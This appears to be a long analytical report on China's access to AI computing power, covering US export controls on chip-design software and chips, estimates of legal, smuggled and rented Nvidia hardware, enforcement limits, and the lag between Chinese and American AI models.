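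### Chip design software

Chip design software, or electronic design automation (EDA), is the software that foreign companies have the most power to withhold from China. EDA tools lay out a chip's transistors, check that signals arrive on time, confirm that the factory can print the design, and simulate the finished chip.

The three leading suppliers of electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to design chips, are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Siemens is German, but its EDA business grew out of an American company it bought in 2017 and is subject to American export rules. In 2025 Xinhua put the three companies' combined share of the Chinese market at more than 70%. China provided about 16% of Synopsys's revenue and 12% of Cadence's.

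A chip designer can switch to Chinese EDA software only if the factory that makes its chips, such as SMIC, also supports that software. Each factory gives its customers a design kit, which describes its transistors and the rules for laying them out, and tests the kit with particular tools. Designers are also cautious about switching because a fault in the software could ruin a chip that took two years to develop.

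In August 2022 BIS announced controls on EDA software for gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel that carries it. Samsung uses these transistors in its 3 nm process and TSMC in its 2 nm process. SMIC still makes the older type with fins, so the controls have had no direct effect on the Ascend 950. They would become a barrier if SMIC tried to move to gate-all-around transistors.

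The restriction of May 2025 was much broader. Starting on 23 May, BIS sent letters telling the three suppliers that they needed a licence to sell EDA software to China. Synopsys stopped taking new orders there. Chinese designers could keep running tools they had already installed, at least until their software licences expired, but they could not count on updates or support. BIS lifted the restriction on 2 July, as part of a deal in which China eased its controls on rare earths. In September, Synopsys said the restrictions had disrupted the start of new chip designs in China.

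The restriction lasted forty days, which was too short to show whether China could manage without the three companies, but it gave every Chinese chip designer a strong reason to try Chinese tools. The US government lifted the restriction in exchange for rare earths, so it may hesitate to impose it again while China still controls them.

Empyrean, the leading Chinese supplier of chip-design software, has a complete set of tools for designing analogue chips and display panels, but not for large digital chips such as AI processors. The United States put Empyrean on the Entity List in December 2024. In 2023 Huawei said that it and its Chinese partners had developed tools for designing chips at 14 nm and above. The 14 nm process is two generations behind the one SMIC uses for Huawei's best chips.

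Huawei has kept designing advanced phone and AI chips even though American suppliers have needed a licence to sell to it since 2019. Outsiders don't know whether it uses old copies of American chip-design (EDA) software, unlicensed copies, or Chinese tools better than those it has described in public. The EDA controls have not stopped Huawei, the Chinese company they were most likely to hurt. They probably do more damage to small designers, who cannot hire hundreds of engineers to make up for missing tools.

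Export controls on software are also hard to enforce because buyers can easily pass it on. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over years of sales to a front for China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List.

### Access to American AI models

AI models are the newest kind of foreign software that Chinese companies use, mainly for writing code. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred majority Chinese-owned companies from its services, wherever they operate. The Chinese government also keeps American chatbots out of the country by requiring public AI services to register with its regulators.

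Neither side's rules fully work, because a programmer can use a foreign network address or buy access from a reseller. In November 2026 TechNode carried a report that ByteDance had tightened its staff's access to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, even for those who paid for it themselves. ByteDance makes its own AI models, so its engineers presumably saw some advantage in paying for foreign ones.

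The outputs of American models are also valuable for distillation, which trains a model on large numbers of a stronger model's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use the outputs to build competing models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have distilled its models. CSIS finds the evidence quite strong, partly because early DeepSeek models often answered "I'm ChatGPT" when users asked what they were. Those answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the web was by then full of text from ChatGPT and a model could have learned the phrase there without distillation.

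In February 2026 Anthropic made a more specific accusation, that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. American companies can close such accounts and hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to a copier. They can't stop distillation completely, because a careful copier can spread its requests across many accounts that look much like those of ordinary customers.

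Distillation lets a Chinese laboratory avoid some of the cost of producing good training examples, but the laboratory still has to train and run its own model. Losing access to American models would slow Chinese developers down, but everything they already have would keep working.

### Does CUDA keep China buying from Nvidia?

The case for selling chips to China rests on the assumption that programmers who use CUDA will keep buying Nvidia's chips. For training, the evidence partly supports this. DeepSeek tried to switch away from Nvidia and failed, iFlytek needed more than 1,000 engineers to switch, and Meituan spent about three years preparing to. A laboratory in a hurry has good reason to stay with Nvidia's chips if it can get them.

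The claim that Chinese companies depend on CUDA was already weak for inference in 2025 and has become weaker. CSIS cites a Barclays forecast that inference would account for 70% of demand for AI computing by 2026, so Chinese companies depend least on CUDA in the larger part of the market.

Most of the work of switching only has to be done once. After DeepSeek has published working code for Ascend, the next company has much less to do. Nvidia built its own lead this way. Demanding customers found the faults, Nvidia fixed them, and the better software attracted more customers. Epoch AI thinks that Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei, because the shortage of chips pushes them to use Ascends and to get as much as possible out of each one. There are signs that this is happening. DeepSeek gave Chinese chipmakers early access to V4 so that they could prepare their software, but had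 not given it to Nvidia or AMD, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*.

Government influence also moves developers to Ascend. DeepSeek first tried to train on Ascend after officials encouraged it, and China Telecom is state-owned. But comparing iFlytek with DeepSeek suggests that the shortage of Nvidia chips matters too. The United States put iFlytek on the Entity List in 2019, so it could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips, and it moved its training to Ascend in 2023. DeepSeek had thousands of Nvidia chips and was reportedly still training on them three years later.

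The move away from Nvidia may be less permanent than supporters of the backfire view claim. DeepSeek's software now runs on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, which makes it easier to leave Nvidia and also to return. Epoch AI observes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can get it. They would probably buy H200s in large numbers if both governments allowed it, but mainly because the H200 is a better chip than Huawei's Ascend. If Huawei's chips caught up, familiarity with CUDA would not keep those customers buying from Nvidia for long.

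Huawei's software may not replace Nvidia's CUDA as the standard in China. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, says that more than ten Chinese chipmakers supported its latest model on launch day. Each chipmaker has to adapt its own software, and a programmer who learns one Chinese system may have to learn another after changing jobs, a problem Nvidia didn't face when it had 90% of the market.

Chinese programmers can also keep writing CUDA code even if Nvidia doesn't sell chips to China, for example by renting Blackwells in Malaysia or using smuggled H100s.

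## How much foreign computing power still reaches Chinese firms

By late 2026 Chinese AI companies could probably use foreign computing power equivalent to about 2.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, compared with about 2 million from Chinese-made chips. Legally purchased chips provide less than a fifth of the foreign total. The rest comes from smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad. Nobody publishes full figures for smuggling or rentals, so the foreign total could easily be wrong by a million in either direction.

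### Legal sales up to 2025

Legal sales are the easiest to count, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts and Nvidia designed several of the chips only for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a tally from April 2026, relies mostly on Epoch AI's data for them:

| Chip | Years of sale | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020–22 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 2022–23 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
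| Nvidia H800 | 2022–23 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024–25 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD chips | Up to 2025 | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| All | | 1,966,000 | 463,000 |

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000, mainly because China's share of Nvidia's worldwide A100 sales is uncertain. The AMD figure looks too high because it counts each MI308X as two thirds of an H100, but a chip that AMD could sell without a licence had at most 30% of an H100's total processing performance. Correcting this would lower the total by only about 12,000.

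Chinese companies bought 13 H20s for every H800, but the H20s can do only twice as much arithmetic in total. They are much more useful for serving users than the figures in the table would imply, because they have fast memory. These sales ended when the United States began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. It later relented, but China then restricted imports.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

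The United States has since approved far more H200s than China has let in. Reuters reported in May 2026 that Washington had cleared sales to 10 Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a reported cap of 75,000 chips per customer, while James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, gives a cap of up to 100,000. The 10 firms could therefore buy at most 750,000 chips under the first cap, or 1 million under the second.

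In July, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should give priority to Chinese chips for inference, according to The Information. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, which in practice meant Hong Kong, and Hong Kong cannot supply enough power for that many chips.

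About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November, two people told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland since Washington allowed the sales.

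On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October (Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, but Nvidia had little reason to send more chips when so many were stuck in Hong Kong.

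The revenue is too small to account for the reported stockpile. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 96,000 H200s, and Nvidia's licensed sales in the previous quarter were tiny. Nvidia may not yet have booked the sale of most of the chips in Hong Kong, or Reuters' sources may have overstated the number. The US limits allow a stockpile of the reported size.

Little of this trade has happened compared with McGuire's forecast of December 2025. He calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in a year until 2028 or 2029. If four large companies split the chips, he wrote, each could have built a data centre three times as powerful as the largest then running. The 40,000 that Grunewald counts are 1.3% of three million. Even if Beijing released all the chips in Hong Kong, the total would be about a fifth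 of three million.

Even small numbers of foreign chips matter for training. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, 10,000 H200s could have trained Meituan's LongCat-2.0 in about 35 days, the same time Meituan needed with 50,000 Chinese chips. Beijing's preference for using H200s in training and Chinese chips in inference therefore makes sense, because it puts the scarce foreign chips where Huawei's are weakest and keeps most of the market for Huawei.

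Chinese companies are also buying weaker Nvidia hardware that needs no licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion. If each card had an H20's TPP, three million would add about 450,000 H100-equivalents, as much as all the legal sales up to 2025. The orders may not all be filled, however, and these cards are also running short, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

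### Counting smuggled chips

Researchers have estimated smuggling in three main ways: from the number of dealers in China, from known cases, and from gaps in trade data.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2024 by multiplying the number of sellers by the chips each one handled. Their median estimate was about 140,000, with a range from about 20,000 to 800,000. The range is wide because journalists had found perhaps 40 to 150 sellers, each of which might handle anywhere from 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The middle values on a logarithmic scale, about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips each, give a total of about 118,000. A handful of very large dealers could push the real figure far above that.

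ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 2025 and reached 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. A single court case raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the most detailed calculation. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch worked out the total twice and averaged the results:

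- **From known cases:** Indictments and press investigations describe 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI discounts these for claims that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scales the rest up on the assumption that outsiders detect about a quarter of all smuggling. Median: 530,000.
- **From dealers:** Epoch AI uses the CNAS method, with more volume during the months when Washington blocked the H20, and assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers. Median: 700,000.

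The figure from known cases depends heavily on the detection rate, which Epoch AI bases partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The plausible range for that rate is 10% to 80%, which alone can change the figure eightfold. Two of the known cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for nearly 90% of the computing power in them. The dealer figure is a useful check because it uses mostly different evidence, but some of the same chips probably appear in both.

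Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case.

### SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts

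The highest recent estimate comes from SemiAnalysis. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 12 November 2026) reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the models that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. SemiAnalysis took the figure from its commercial database, which tracks where AI chips are made and where they go. For years the firm has found more chips leaving the factories than it can find in data centres outside China.

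Converting gigawatts to chips depends on how much power each chip uses. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* gives "up to 1.5 million" chips, which implies one kilowatt per chip. A B200 draws roughly that much by itself, without the rest of the server, the network or the cooling. The table's figures are based on the assumption that these double the power needed per chip.

| What the 1.5 GW covers | Power per chip | Chips | H100-equivalents |
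|---|---|---|---|
| H100s or H200s alone | 0.7 kW | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| H100s or H200s with servers and cooling | 1.4 kW | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| B200s alone | 1.0 kW | 1.5 million | 3.4 million |
| B200s with servers and cooling | 2.0 kW | 750,000 | 1.7 million |

Analysts usually include the servers when they give data-centre power, so 1.1–1.7 million H100-equivalents is the most likely reading. The Supermicro case supports this. Grunewald says the servers in that case, with about 80,000 chips by Epoch AI's count, would need more than 100 megawatts, which works out to at least 1.25 kilowatts per chip.

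SemiAnalysis published some of its evidence on 4 December. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping there. The ratio is weaker evidence of smuggling than it seems, because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went next. Any Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore widens the gap, even an ordinary one that needs no licence.

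Prices are better evidence. The servers that China imports from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000–450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the imports visible in public trade statistics are worth about $11 billion or more for 2026. If a server with eight B200s costs $400,000, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers containing 220,000 chips, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s.

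This helps reconcile the estimates. Epoch AI's 660,000 stops at the end of 2025. Adding 500,000 for 2026 gives nearly 1.2 million, which is consistent with the likely interpretation of SemiAnalysis's figure. The match is only approximate because the $11 billion includes some ordinary servers and omits chips that take other routes. SemiAnalysis thinks the largest source is re-exports from the United States.

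Smuggled chips may also deliver less computing power than their specifications suggest. Nvidia does not service them, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how easily other engineers can repair a large cluster of them. Buyers evidently still think they are worth the trouble. By the end of October, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. That is about 750,000 yuan per chip, three times what Huawei asks for a 950DT card, which has about half the arithmetic speed.

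### Supermicro, Megaspeed and other cases

Court cases have so far established only a small part of these totals. The Hao Global plea deal covers 1,776 H100-class chips believed to have reached China. The largest case began in March 2026, when American prosecutors charged several people at the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, in connection with $2.5 billion of servers sent to a front company. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China and specifically traces $510 million worth there in April and May 2025. According to Grunewald, the buyer was reportedly OBON, a company in Bangkok. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity, so OBON would have needed a large share of it to run these servers itself.

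Singapore has its own cases. Police there arrested three people over servers worth $390 million, Quartz reports. The chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, has pleaded not guilty to charges of running a smuggling operation. Epoch AI's list includes about 10,000 chips worth $250 million for Aperia.

Megaspeed is the hardest case to classify. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, worth at least $4.6 billion, and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found 86,000 chips. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially"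 all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said Nvidia counted every one.

Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the Justice Department has taken over the investigation. If Nvidia's later count is right, Epoch AI's total for known cases falls by 111,000 H100-equivalents, or two fifths. But two people who know a former Megaspeed executive told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, through which Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Megaspeed may have bought some of those chips itself.

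In November, Bloomberg reported on Chinese financing documents that describe the AI company Moonshot as renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the documents.

### Renting abroad

Chinese companies also use foreign chips that never enter China. In one contract, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). These have the computing power of about 34,000 H100s, which is 45 times what a data centre may now provide to Chinese customers without a licence.

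Estimates of the total vary widely:

- ChinaTalk estimated about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up known and suspected projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and allowed for ones that nobody had found. The largest uncertainty was a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia.
- King put the total between 670,000 and 9 million in May. The low figure comes from reported deals. The high one is all the computing power for rent worldwide, after subtracting what leading American laboratories use. King thinks the truth is probably near the low end.
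- The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected about a million at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later, according to Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *China’s AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs*.

Kok and colleagues also cite Sigrid Wang of the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, who estimates that Chinese companies get about 30% of their AI computing power from data centres abroad.

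The Institute for Progress's forecast of one million for the end of 2026 is no higher than ChinaTalk's estimate for April, although construction continued all year. ChinaTalk's estimate was probably somewhat too high, or the institute's forecast too low. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported the forecast for 2027 on 26 October, before the November rule. That forecast is now best read as an estimate of what the rule could prevent, up to 1.8 million H100-equivalents in one year, which is more than all of China's chip designers together are likely to make in 2026.

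The delay in sending data does not seem to prevent Chinese companies from using distant chips for large-scale training, although a ChinaTalk article says it probably would. During training, the chips exchange most of their data with each other inside the data centre, and a delay of a tenth of a second in sending progress reports to an engineer in Beijing would not matter. A reader commenting on the article suggested a more likely obstacle, which is China's restrictions on exporting its citizens' data.

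The rental market began to stall as soon as the rule came out. Downing reported that in early November Nvidia had already told its overseas cloud partners to keep 51% of their business non-Chinese. Under that limit, a site with 10,000 H200s could have rented up to 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, compared with 758 under the new rule.

After 16 November at least two of Nvidia's server partners, Dell and Supermicro according to Nanos and colleagues, suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues also cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four countries in the region. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

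These reports concern new capacity. Existing data centres can keep serving Chinese customers without a licence until 17 February 2027, so most of the million H100-equivalents were probably still in use in early December. But if the operators get no new chips, the total that Chinese firms rent will stop growing well before that deadline.

### Adding the channels up

The table combines the estimates for late 2026. The range for smuggling in 2026 is a rough judgement. The low end assumes that half of the $11 billion was for ordinary servers, and the high end is SemiAnalysis's 1.7 million minus Epoch AI's 660,000.

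| Channel | H100-equivalents | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal sales up to 2025 | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| H200s admitted in 2026 | 40,000 | Up to 200,000 | Grunewald; AsiaOne for the upper limit |
| Smuggled up to 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Smuggled in 2026 | 500,000 | 250,000–1 million | Calculated from Nanos and colleagues |
| Rented abroad | 1,000,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Institute for Progress; range from ChinaTalk |
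| All foreign | 2.7 million | | |

Chinese-made chips add about 2 million, counting the 904,000 in ChinaTalk's tally and the roughly 1.1 million that Chinese designers are likely to produce in 2026. Foreign chips would then provide 57% of the 4.7 million total. The foreign amount is about an eighth of what Nvidia makes in 2026 alone.

Some chips could appear in this table twice. If Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips were in its warehouses all along, they belong under renting, not smuggling. The servers in the Moonshot documents would be both smuggled and rented, but only the smuggling row should include them. SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts overlaps with Epoch AI's estimate, so adding the two would count some capacity twice. Rented chips may serve customers from other countries for part of the day. The table also assumes that every A100 from 2020 still works.

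The foreign total leaves out the H200s in Hong Kong and the RTX Pro cards. Adding all 600,000 of the H200s would raise it to 3.3 million.

A second article from ChinaTalk gives some support to the earlier estimates for computing power inside China. It estimated the total from what Chinese companies need to train their models and serve their users. Its author had not seen the first article's result, but both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips. The author admits that the two estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

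The other check on ChinaTalk's figures is an official count. According to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) If officials counted 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's figures for computing inside China add up to the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s.

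Wang's estimate fits less well, because a million rented H100-equivalents is 21% of 4.7 million, not 30%. Either Chinese companies rent more than a million, or many of the chips counted inside China are not in use.

### Whether enforcement can hold

BIS has few people to check any of this. In 2025 it reportedly had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. It often relies on Nvidia to inspect Nvidia's own customers, as it did with Megaspeed. Even a good inspection shows only where the chips were that day. Enforcement is also slow. The $510 million of Supermicro servers had reached China by the end of May 2025, and the charges came ten months later. Chinese law does not prohibit selling banned chips once they are in China.

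Rented computing should be easier to police. The owner of a data centre with thousands of chips can't hide the building or its electricity supply, and depends on Nvidia for the next generation of chips. But it is hard to know who the customers are. The four big American cloud companies all declined to tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, but it never put the requirement into force.

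Patel and colleagues argue that Washington gains from letting Chinese laboratories rent foreign computing power, because American companies earn the profits, the United States can monitor what the laboratories do and cut them off almost instantly, and the laboratories have slightly less reason to use Chinese chips. The ability to monitor them and cut them off is mostly theoretical, since BIS only began to map the rentals in August 2026, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

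Chinese customers can also use data centres in the United States, which the November rule does not appear to cover. The Carnegie Endowment warned that restricting access only to data centres outside the United States would push them to American ones. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would let BIS control remote access to both.

Location checks could help detect smuggled chips. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within one millisecond must be within 100 kilometres of it. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is where its owner says it is, but a slow one may only mean that the network is congested. Nvidia developed software of this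 kind in 2025 but made it optional, so it will not locate chips already in China unless their operators install it.

Stricter rules on one channel also make the others more profitable. During the H20 ban of 2025, the *Financial Times* found that dealers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips in China within about three months. If the November rule removes several hundred thousand rented H100-equivalents, some of that demand will go to smugglers, at prices that have already tripled. Smuggling probably won't replace all of the lost computing power. Smuggling half a million B200s a year would require moving more than 60,000 eight-chip servers past suppliers who now face criminal investigations.

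### What would settle the count

Company records already contain much of the missing information. The licence applications that the November rule requires will give BIS its first systematic count of rented computing. If the total is far below a million H100-equivalents, either the estimates were too high or many operators did not apply. BIS could tell which by comparing the applications with Nvidia's sales to the same operators.

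Nvidia could make smuggling easier to estimate by publishing how many of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips it matched by serial number, and where those chips were. Governments in Southeast Asia could compare the number of AI chips that entered each country in servers with the number its data centres can power. OBON's orders look suspicious by this test. If several hundred thousand more chips had entered than the data centres could power, that would support SemiAnalysis's estimate. If most of the chips were found in working data centres, estimates of smuggling would have to fall, and estimates of how much computing power Chinese firms rent might have to rise.

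## How much the chip shortage holds back Chinese AI

By most estimates, the best Chinese AI models in 2026 trailed the best American ones by four to eight months. Chinese companies have stayed that close with far less computing power, so the shortage has so far set them back by months rather than years. It probably harms their research and the services they can offer more than their big training runs, and harm to research takes a while to show up in test scores.

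### Four uses of computing power

| Use | What it needs | What a company short of chips does |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Thousands of closely linked chips for weeks | Trains a smaller model or takes longer |
| Experiments | Many smaller runs, all year round | Tests fewer ideas |
| Post-training | Fast memory, to generate huge numbers of practice answers | Gives the model less practice |
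| Serving users | Fast memory, at any number of sites | Raises prices, limits use or makes users wait |

The $5.6 million often quoted as the cost of DeepSeek's V3 model covers little beyond the final training run. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 multiplies 2,788,000 chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The total excludes earlier research and experiments, and only about 5,000 of the hours went into post-training. CSIS cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, based on anonymous industry sources, that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 40,000 weaker Nvidia chips, and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. On the H100s and H800s alone, the V3 run would have taken less than six days. The $5.6 million is a fair measure of the run's efficiency, but a very poor guide to the cost of building a company that can carry out such a run.

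A large Chinese company can protect its final training run from the chip shortage more easily than its other computing, because the run lasts only a month or two and the company can reserve its best chips for it. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have reached mainland China. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, they could together carry out 10^26 operations, ten times what Meituan used to pre-train LongCat-2.0, in about three months. Several companies share those chips, so none could do this alone today, but one company could feasibly obtain enough.

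Experiments are harder to protect from the chip shortage. Engineers test an idea by training two small models, one with it and one without, and repeat the test at larger sizes if the idea helps. Most ideas fail, and some that work in a small model stop working in a large one. A company with few chips therefore finds fewer improvements and has less reason to trust the ones it finds. In 2023, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained High-Flyer's early chip purchases by saying, "We always wanted to carry out larger-scale experiments."

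Post-training now relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. This can improve a model a lot without another long pre-training run. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the company's internal capability index, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). DeepSeek's post-training cost about 0.2% as much as pre-training for V3, and more than 10% for V3.2 a year later, according to V3.2's technical report. Most of this work is generating answers, so the H20's fast memory should suit it well.

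Serving users can take more computing power than any of these. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to an official estimate that Tao cites. Tencent's office assistant, WorkBuddy, alone processes over 100 trillion tokens a day, according to company results reported in *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026). Serving takes about two operations per token for each parameter the model uses. If WorkBuddy's models used 48 billion parameters per token, as LongCat-2.0 does, and had to process every token from scratch, one day of use would take about as much computation as pre-training LongCat-2.0. The real amount is much smaller, because an office assistant repeatedly processes the same documents and the servers can store and reuse the results. But even at a tenth of that amount, ten days of use would take about as much computation as pre-training LongCat-2.0.

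Customers therefore compete with researchers for the same chips. Lin Junyang of Alibaba complained in January 2026 that meeting customers' demands took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to its next generation of models.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

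The lag varies a lot from one release to the next. Four leading Chinese models released between July and December 2025 all scored about 145: two from Alibaba, one from Moonshot and DeepSeek-V3.2. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April. When V3.2 came out in December, more than seven months after o3, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already reached 154.

The closest comparison for 2026 is between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and the best closed ones are American. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average gap since January at four months, or 8 points on the index. In October 2025, Epoch AI found a gap of three months.

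These figures imply that the leading models have been improving faster. Epoch AI gives an average rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, but 8 points in four months is a rate of 24 a year. Anthropic's internal version of the index shows a similar pace, rising 4.7 points in the two months between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August, according to 机器之心. So the lag in months can shrink even if the difference in ability stays the same or grows.

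The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also evaluated DeepSeek in May 2026, partly on questions that DeepSeek could not have seen. In an online discussion titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one participant took the results to mean that DeepSeek had tuned its model well for public tests but that the model was less capable than GPT-5.5 on unfamiliar ones. The same person offered a less charitable reading, that American models do best on tests that only the American government can run. Both readings could be right, because keeping questions secret stops companies from training for the test but also stops anyone else from checking the result.

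Other rankings give the gap as a percentage, and they make it look tiny:

- Stanford University's annual AI Index put it at 2.7% early in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).
- Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the news company, found a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)).
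- The state-run newspaper China Daily gave about 3% in October, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

As tests become too easy, the percentage gap between two models' scores makes the weaker model look better than it is. If one model answers 97% of the questions correctly and another answers 94%, the gap is about 3%, but the second model makes twice as many mistakes. A shrinking percentage gap therefore doesn't prove that the lag in months is shrinking too.

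These comparisons leave out unreleased models. In November 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, or three or four months of progress at the recent pace. Chinese companies may also be holding back better models, but they have not published scores for any.

Since 2022, Chinese models' lag behind American ones has shrunk from more than a year to well under a year. Most of the narrowing happened by January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out a month after OpenAI's o1 and scored about three points lower. Since then the lag has varied between about four and eight months, with no clear trend.

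### Signs that the shortage is real

On 18 November 2026, two days after the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its limit on rented computing, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company now faced limits on both renting and building computing capacity. He said that training would inevitably suffer and that the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model might take longer (钛媒体's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026)). "It sets everyone back in China," he said, according to Kok and colleagues.

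Lau had reason to emphasise the American rule, because Tencent had just reported lower sales than analysts expected and a 6% fall in operating profit. But Tencent's spending suggests that it had the money for more chips and could not get them. In the third quarter it paid about 86 billion yuan (almost $13 billion) in advance, which turned its free cash flow from plus 16.9 billion yuan to minus 69.1 billion, and Tencent went from having net cash to having net debt. After the rule came out, it withdrew from some of its prepaid computing contracts.

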